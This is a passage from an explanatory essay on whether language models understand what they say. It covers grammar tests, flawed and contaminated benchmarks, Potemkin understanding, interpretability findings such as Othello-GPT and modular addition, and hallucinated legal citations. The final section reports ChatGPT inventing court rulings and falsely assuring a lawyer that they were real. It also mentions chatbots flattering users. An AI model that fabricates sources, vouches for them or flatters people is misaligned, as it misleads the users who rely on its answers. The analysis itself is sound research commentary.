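| A role among other concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Yes, if statistical links amount to inferential ones | Yes, on the same condition |
| An internal state selected for tracking the world (Mollo and Millière) | No | Yes, for some states |

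No discovery about how models work would overturn Searle's answer, but one might overturn Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, although their conclusion sounds just as final. They say that an implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to things and vary as those things do, and that an implicit intention consists of a thought's role in producing what a speaker says. Researchers might find both by examining a model's internals.

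## What do test results show about understanding?

On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do, so test results are direct evidence of it. Fluency is one such result. In 2011, one of the best language models wrote about "consistent street forests", and its developers were pleased that most of its text was grammatical. Current chatbots write many pages with almost no grammatical errors. They must have some command of grammar to do this, but fluency alone doesn't show whether they follow sentence structure or rely on shortcuts that happen to work for common sentences.

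### The keys to the cabinet

Checking whether a model gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones is not a reliable test of its grammar. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) shows this with an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 gave "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical sentence was about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

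Linguists therefore use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the point of grammar they want to test. A model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should satisfy

$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}) > P(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}).$$

The context is the same for both verbs, so neither makes the story more plausible. A program that only counts sequences of up to four words can't pass, because no such sequence includes both "keys" and the verb. Experimenters can defeat programs that count longer sequences by putting more words between the two. They also run the test with "key" to check that the model isn't just favouring the more common verb. GPT-2 preferred the right verb in all but a few cases. People asked to produce the verb in such sentences get it right 85% of the time.

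A model can still pass by a shortcut. On parts of BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, a program that counts short word sequences does fairly well, because the collection doesn't control for how common the sequences are. Researchers can better rule out shortcuts by choosing what the model trains on. Millière and Buckner describe models that trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were side by side, but still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated the two.

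These results count against some well-known predictions. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, since neither had ever occurred. As late as 2015, Everaert and colleagues argued in a review that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in grammatical structures. Models have since learned this type of grammatical dependency from text.

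Some linguists reply that none of this concerns human language, and one group titled its December 2025 paper *Large language models are not about language*. Futrell and Mahowald describe two arguments for this view. The first is that models differ so much from people in design, and train on so much more text, that they are irrelevant to how people learn. The second is that neural networks can approximate almost any pattern, so their success with language is as uninformative as that of Ptolemy's epicycles, which could fit any planet's path despite wrongly putting the Earth at the centre.

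The first argument has some force. Millière and Buckner agree that large models don't directly challenge the view that children need innate constraints to learn grammar from the little they hear, but that view is about children. The second argument requires giving up the older claim that grammar can't be learned from text, since a general-purpose network that picks up grammar from text shows that it can. Both sides could therefore accept that models have a good command of English syntax. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model can master the form of an utterance without working out what it implies, so tests of grammar leave most of the question of understanding open.

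### When the test is at fault

Well-controlled tests are less common outside grammar, and scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, did both. A model receives a bug report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

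Software engineers re-examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so working fixes failed. The flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems probably explain much of what looked like a lack of skill.

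The right answers were also suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the bug report didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the report and the official fix word for word. Physics benchmarks have similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations and that models have nearly exhausted the leading benchmarks.

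Bad questions can also make a model seem confused. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, showed five models definitions from an international standard, some genuine and some subtly altered. Most models caught the altered definitions but also rejected many genuine ones, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards rejection. However, the prompt they print gives the definition without the term it defines. One genuine definition describes a variable that determines a neural network's structure and training. This is correct only if the term is "hyperparameter" or something very close to it, so a human expert would have to guess too.

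### New arrangements of familiar parts

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". To find out whether the same is true of language models, researchers test them on new combinations of familiar words and structures. Ordinary training text contains nearly every construction, so they train transformers on artificial datasets that deliberately leave some combinations out.

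According to Millière and Buckner, transformers in early tests could use a word as an object almost perfectly after seeing it only as a subject in training, but they failed almost completely on sentences nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced some of the failures, which had looked like a limit on what transformers could learn, to the benchmark. Its answers were logical formulas written in a way that happened to link certain structures to certain positions, and the models had learned those links. When researchers removed such coincidences from the training data without changing its meaning, the same type of model did much better.

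In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented tasks, each with its own rules, to teach it to work out new rules from a few examples. It was as accurate as people on new tasks and made some of the same mistakes. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than its training had included.

Current models show a similar unevenness. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ordering problems, such as working out who is tallest from a list of comparisons. A longer list makes the problem more complex without requiring any new idea. Strong models do well up to some level of complexity and fail beyond it. This is evidence that they haven't perfectly mastered the general rule, but people who know exactly what "taller" means also lose track of long lists, and nobody concludes that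 they don't understand the word.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to reason within invented frameworks, including one based on Aristotle's physics. GPT-5.5 passed every part of the Aristotelian test in four of five attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of five. Anyone who defines understanding as an ability has to decide how often a system must succeed before it counts as having that ability, and there is no obvious answer.

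### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one and write one, so an exam needs only a few questions about haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models that can define a concept can also use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

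The study treats an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant string, such as a possible definition or example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is then a minimal set of questions $S$ that exposes every human misunderstanding:

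$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

The guarantee covers only interpretations in $F_h$. A model could misunderstand a concept in a way that people don't and still answer every question in $S$ correctly. The researchers call this potemkin understanding. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but when it had to complete a line so that it rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

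In the main experiment, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

| Task | Published failure rate | Range across models | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
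| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The published rate for judging examples is double the share of wrong answers, so that a model that guesses scores 1.

To test whether the models had wrong but stable ideas of the concepts, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example and then, in a separate query, to judge which it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers. In another procedure, models wrote and answered new questions about a concept and then graded their own answers. The grades conflicted with what the models had set out to write about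 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average.

A critical post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, points out that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not prove understanding even in people. The post also says that doubling the failure rates makes them look worse, and it halves all three columns to undo this. But the study describes doubling only for tasks where a guess would be right half the time, so the two 40% figures should not be halved. Even at the halved rates, the critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models.

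These objections weaken the claim that no human would answer as the models did, but not the main finding that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could use the concept.

### Has the gap closed?

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied that study's design to newer models, using ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in this standard form.

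The researchers then gave these models and two others five more tasks for each puzzle. The models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid pairs from corrupted ones, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. They completed all five tasks for 21% to 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their standard scores. On 50 newly written puzzles, they completed all five for 1% to 8%.

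Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. If the tasks were independent, a model with a 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues put more weight on how often models contradicted themselves. When a model had written a correct program for a puzzle but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. A low rate is to be expected, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. The 21% must come mostly from programs that worked on the original examples but failed on other cases.

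Each task also began in a new session, without the model's earlier program, so the model had to infer the rule again. Some failures may have come from not finding the rule a second time rather than from misapplying it. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks for 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. At least part of the apparent gap in the model's grasp of a rule is therefore inconsistency between attempts.

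Written-out reasoning can help a great deal. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem, as it was better at applying a specification than at writing out what the specification accepts. When it reasoned first, the gap between its two scores on one type of task fell from 0.26 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models also tend to have smaller gaps. All 15 models in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) were better at comprehending a person's situation than at reasoning about what it allowed them to do. Their reasoning scores were 24% lower on average, but GPT-6.1-sol's was only 5% lower.

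A model that never contradicts itself may still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce examples and explanations for 491 concepts and then judge their own work. The models that agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Ten models provide only weak evidence of a general rule, and consistency didn't predict which concepts a particular model would get wrong. Still, the result is a reason to check a model's answers even when they are coherent.

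### What the successes of 2026 refute

ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in interactive environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

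The November scores showed that the March scores did not mark a permanent limit on what language models can do. The difference between the two November scores shows that a result depends on the whole system, including the software around the model. Developers also had eight months to train on similar puzzles, so the November results may overstate how well the model would cope with a wholly new type of environment.

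Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude that neither leaked answers nor lenient marking can explain, since there was no earlier proof to copy and a computer checked all 17 million lines. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof was the joint work of a mathematician and a model. But Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude far outpaced him near the end. On an ability-based account, it would be hard to find better evidence that a model understands some mathematics.

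The proof refutes the claim that models can only reassemble answers they have seen, and the stronger forms of the claim that their reasoning collapses on unfamiliar problems. The Potemkin study and its successors are still evidence for the more modest claim that models are unreliable in ways people are not, which the proof doesn't refute. A system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems easier, so its understanding of haikus, for example, has to be tested directly.

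No test result could refute the view that understanding requires consciousness, or Searle's view that running a program is never enough for understanding. But people who hold these views can't consistently cite a model's failures as support, because they wouldn't count its successes as evidence against their views.

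## What has been found inside the models?

On a model-based account of understanding, what matters is inside the system, so a test score is only indirect evidence. Language models are much easier to look inside than brains. Researchers can record all of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and can change any of them to see what happens to the output. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, has found internal structures that nobody designed and that closely match a game board, a street map and a rule of arithmetic. It has also found many shortcuts.

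### How to show that a model represents something

A model that reliably continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may be tracking whether the subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain what researchers would have to show.

They would start with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read one property from the activations. They run many sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer and label each sentence as singular or plural. The simplest probe is linear. It computes

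$$w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $w$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns, and it answers "plural" if the result is positive and "singular" if it is negative. If the probe is right about sentences it has not seen before, the activations contain information about grammatical number.

The model might not use that information, so researchers also need to test what happens when they change it. If the model uses the information about grammatical number, erasing only that information should cause agreement errors. Lasri and colleagues erased it in 2022 and found that the model made these errors.

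A representation must also be able to be wrong. As with the frog that snaps at a bee, calling an internal state wrong requires an account of what it is supposed to track, such as a history of selection for tracking it. Given such an account, researchers can investigate individual mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural", and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model had misrepresented the subject. If the probe reads "singular", the model had represented the number correctly and the error arose later.

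Interventions are important because probes succeed more easily than one might expect. Gurnee and Tegmark used the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, to predict where places are, and described what they found as the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to appear with. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the static vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Static vectors made for individual Wikipedia articles, rather than for the words in a name, predicted when historical figures died as well as a small Llama-2 model did.

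Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered them poorly. A probe may therefore locate Lyon because "Lyon" appears near other French words, even if the model contains nothing like a map. Barenholtz's study does not address experiments that change the activations, so its results are not evidence against them.

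### Features and the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers use linear probes to look for directions in the space of possible activations. Many researchers think that models generally store properties and things as directions, which they call features. For example, the further the activations lie along the "plural" direction, the more strongly the model represents a sentence's subject as plural.

A layer with 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model needs features for far more things than that. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the leading explanation, superposition, in which a model packs in more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. The price is interference. If two directions are 80 degrees apart, activating one at strength 1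 produces a false reading of $\cos 80^\circ$, or about 0.17, on the other. Models can usually tolerate this because few features are relevant to any one text, and because their layers filter out weak signals. (Beckmann and Queloz quote a popular claim that 100 dimensions have room for 100,000 directions within two degrees of a right angle. This is mathematically impossible, since some pair would have to be more than five degrees off, but the number of roughly perpendicular directions does grow very quickly with the number of dimensions.)

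Superposition makes individual activations hard to interpret, because each one contributes to many features. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce one layer's activations after passing them through a much wider middle layer. Training penalises the autoencoder unless nearly all the numbers in the middle layer are close to zero. If the original layer was combining only a few features, the autoencoder does best by giving each feature its own number. Researchers then label the feature by looking at which texts make that number large. The method is still disputed, since an autoencoder can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts, so a label such as "bridge feature" is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

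Researchers at Anthropic tested one such hypothesis in 2024. Using a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Similar bridges activated it weakly, but it reached its highest values only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. They then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude had previously said that it had none. Now it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. It also kept bringing up the bridge whatever the topic.

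The experiment shows that the feature influences what Claude writes in the way its label predicts. Block's look-up machine has no comparable feature, because changing one entry in its table of conversations would affect only the conversations that reach that entry. But the experiment used activations ten times their normal maximum, which never occur in ordinary use, so it is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does.

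### A game board from lists of moves

The best-known evidence that a model can represent a changing situation comes from Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show which squares are black now.

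Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on championship games and another on computer-generated games of random legal moves. In one test, they removed every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The model still made legal moves in games with that opening.

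They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but more complex ones had an error rate as low as 1.7%. The complex probes may, however, have been computing the board state themselves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes were almost perfectly accurate when they classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so it makes sense for it to record discs relative to the player about to move.

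Both teams also changed the activations so that a disc switched colour in the model's record of the board. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it relies on this record to choose moves.

Later researchers found that Othello-GPT keeps its record of the board through a large collection of local rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. Near the end, the model seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few moves remain. Millière and Buckner take the local rules as evidence against a single, globally consistent method. They also note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plans by playing out future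 moves.

### From memorised sums to a rule

Nanda and colleagues trained another small network, a one-layer transformer, on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once round the clock and lands on 13. The network learned to do this from many sums with their answers, without an explanation of the rule.

The model soon got all the training sums right but failed on most of the sums that the researchers had held back, as it would if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

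When they examined the trained network, they found that it turned each number into an angle, $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$, and added angles with the formulas taught in school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

Going past 113 then causes no difficulty, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ a score that is in essence

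$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

The number $k$ sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The network used five values of $k$. Three values chosen for illustration are enough to show why one would not do:

| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=40$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
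| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With $k=1$ alone, 14 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 13, and with $k=2$ alone, 69 does too. Only 13 scores well for all three values of $k$.

The switch from memorising to the rule depended on a penalty for large weights, because a big table of memorised answers incurs a large penalty. The researchers switched off different parts of the network at different points in training and found that the components that carry out the rule had formed gradually while the memorised answers were still there. Accuracy jumped when those answers disappeared. In effect, the network started as something like LOOK-UP and became something like EQUATION.

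### Three levels of understanding, and a mix of methods

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to distinguish three levels of understanding, based on the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or instances are connected.

| Level | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions and appearances of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
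| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's record of the board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | The circuit for modular addition |

The classification improves on asking whether models understand in general, because a model can reach one level on a topic without reaching the next. Its best examples of the two higher levels come from small networks. Researchers have also found circuits in commercial models, but those findings are messier.

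Large models typically use several methods at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at around 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", which ranges from general rules to crude rules of thumb and memorised text. The methods can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, whatever they are about, but other mechanisms can override it. For example, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

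Merullo and colleagues (2025) found more systematic evidence that models mix memory with reasoning. They removed components of a language model's weights that affect its predictions on only a few inputs. The model then became much worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived.

These findings help explain the uneven test results. A model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it may still have a representation of the concept, since other mechanisms may have produced the wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models are harder to trust because we can't tell from their correct answers whether a principle produced them. People use rules of thumb too, but they can notice this and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

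### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can predict extremely well and still have an incoherent picture of its domain. They trained transformers on directions for trips across Manhattan's street network, which had 4,580 intersections. Each trip was written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as north or south-east. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on the routes that were shortest after allowing for imaginary traffic, and a third on random walks.

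All three models nearly always proposed a legal turn, but this can be a very weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

Their stricter tests examine longer series of turns. If two routes have brought the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, any series of turns that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. It should accept different continuations after routes that lead to different places.

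| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they forced detours by replacing one turn in ten with the legal turn the model rated least likely, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 6%. The random-route model was much less affected by detours, and 97% of its routes were valid even when random legal turns replaced half of its choices.

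The test of whether a model treats routes to the same place alike is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations and counted a single mismatch as complete failure. If mismatches were independent, a model would score 0.50 with only about 2.3% of continuations mismatched.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-route model and found a much better map than its directions had suggested. They could read 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn took the taxi to the destination in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The evidence for streets was good but weaker. When they activated an intersection's feature and then gave the model a turn,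 the correct next intersection gained the most activation for 76.6% of streets.

They traced the bad turns to superposition. The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, where their features interfere with one another. On long trips that are still far from their destination, which rarely occur in training, the signal for the taxi's current position weakens. The feature for another intersection can then become the strongest, and the model produces a turn that would be legal there. In one common type of failure, removing the interference eliminated about 80% of the probability the model gave to illegal turns. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features.

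They also re-examined the paired-route test. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during difficult continuations. For this model, Vafa and colleagues had good evidence of unreliable navigation but were wrong to infer that the map was incoherent. The models trained on shortest routes may not have equally good maps, since they did far worse on the original tests.

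Othello shows a similar effect of training data. Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating identical boards alike, and the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. Expert players, like drivers who take the shortest route, avoid most of the situations that would reveal how their domain works. The 0.98 score also suggests that many local rules can together produce coherent behaviour.

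Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models with puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but it scored 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now an old model. The experiment used prompts and did not examine activations, so the taxi case is a reason not to infer too much about what was inside GPT-4.

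### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be without knowing the law of gravity, which Isaac Newton published decades later. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

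They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed little help to find the pattern

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Instead its predictions were poor, and a program that searched for formulas to describe them found a different law for each sample of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part at all. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

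The same study found that models trained on Othello, when fine-tuned to draw the board, often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move rewards a model for telling boards apart only when this improves its predictions. Beckmann and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar but distinct features.

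Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

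Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They worked with simpler simulations and varied how many past positions the model could use.

| Positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

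A model given 100 past positions of a planet can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse to them. Two positions show too little of the curve to do this easily, but they are enough to calculate the next position from Newton's law. The models with longer histories made better predictions, so nothing in their training would have favoured a switch from fitting ellipses to applying Newton's law.

This reply does more to explain the original failure than to refute it. The figures come from linear probes, which show that the model contains information about forces but not that it uses that information. They also don't show that the model could apply the force law to a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested. The experiments do count against the assumption that good prediction requires one particular model of the world. An ellipse is an accurate model of an orbit's shape, and someone who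 fits one understands something about orbits, although not why planets follow them.

### What a model-based account can conclude

If understanding means having and using the right internal structure, then some networks understand some things. Othello-GPT's internal record of the board matches the real board, and changing that record changes its moves accordingly. The network that does modular addition contains the rule. Someone who denies that these networks understand their narrow subjects would have to add another requirement for understanding, such as consciousness, a connection to real boards and discs, or an ability to plan with the structure.

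The Othello findings also bear on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that models lack even implicit beliefs and intentions. The features for the squares vary with the discs on them, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit belief. The interventions show that these features help produce the moves, as a thought must in an implicit intention. People can still dispute whether the features count as thoughts, but it is no longer plausible to claim that models could not contain anything of that general kind.

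The case is less complete for commercial chatbots, because the many separate features and circuits researchers have identified cover only parts of what the models do. The main difficulty there for a model-based account is that, unlike LOOK-UP and EQUATION, which were separate programs, a large model can contain both a general rule and a table of memorised answers for the same subject, and either may produce a given reply. We should probably judge such a model as we judge a student who has learned the method but sometimes guesses. The student understands the subject to some extent, but we can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the student used the method.

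## When has fluent output been wrong or harmful?

When a language model guesses, a lawyer, a patient or a government department may act on the answer. Courts, doctors and journalists have recorded many such cases since 2023. The cases support different conclusions about whether models understand what they write, depending on what went wrong.

Many cases involve false statements, such as a citation of a court ruling that doesn't exist. These errors may show only a lack of knowledge, and people who understand a subject well misremember things too. Harmful advice can consist entirely of true sentences, and it is better evidence of a failure to understand when it misses what the person was really asking. Chatbots also flatter people by agreeing with what they already believe, but this is weak evidence either way, because a flatterer may know the belief is wrong.

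### Court rulings that never existed

Early in 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, had to show that a client had sued the airline Avianca in time. His firm had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. When he asked for supporting cases, and then for more, ChatGPT made them up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel lists six decisions that the lawyers eventually admitted were fake.

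The decisions looked real. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number, a citation in the standard format and a panel of three real federal judges. The colleague who signed the filing had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors, so he had checked little except its fluency. When the judge demanded copies of the cases, the lawyers handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available in the two main legal databases. (Not every falsehood came from ChatGPT. To gain time, the colleague told the court that he was on vacation when he wasn't.)

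The reasoning in the fake decisions was much worse than their formatting. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. In *Petersen v. Iran Air*, ChatGPT confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state, and the decision cites itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". These errors are better evidence about understanding than the invention of the cases, because someone who understood the law could forge a ruling but would be unlikely to lose track of who was suing whom. They are evidence about the ChatGPT of early 2023, though, and later models can stay consistent over far longer arguments.

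Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly.

### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects court decisions of this kind. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

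The number of cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than it then held for the fourth quarter, so some of the added cases must be from earlier quarters.

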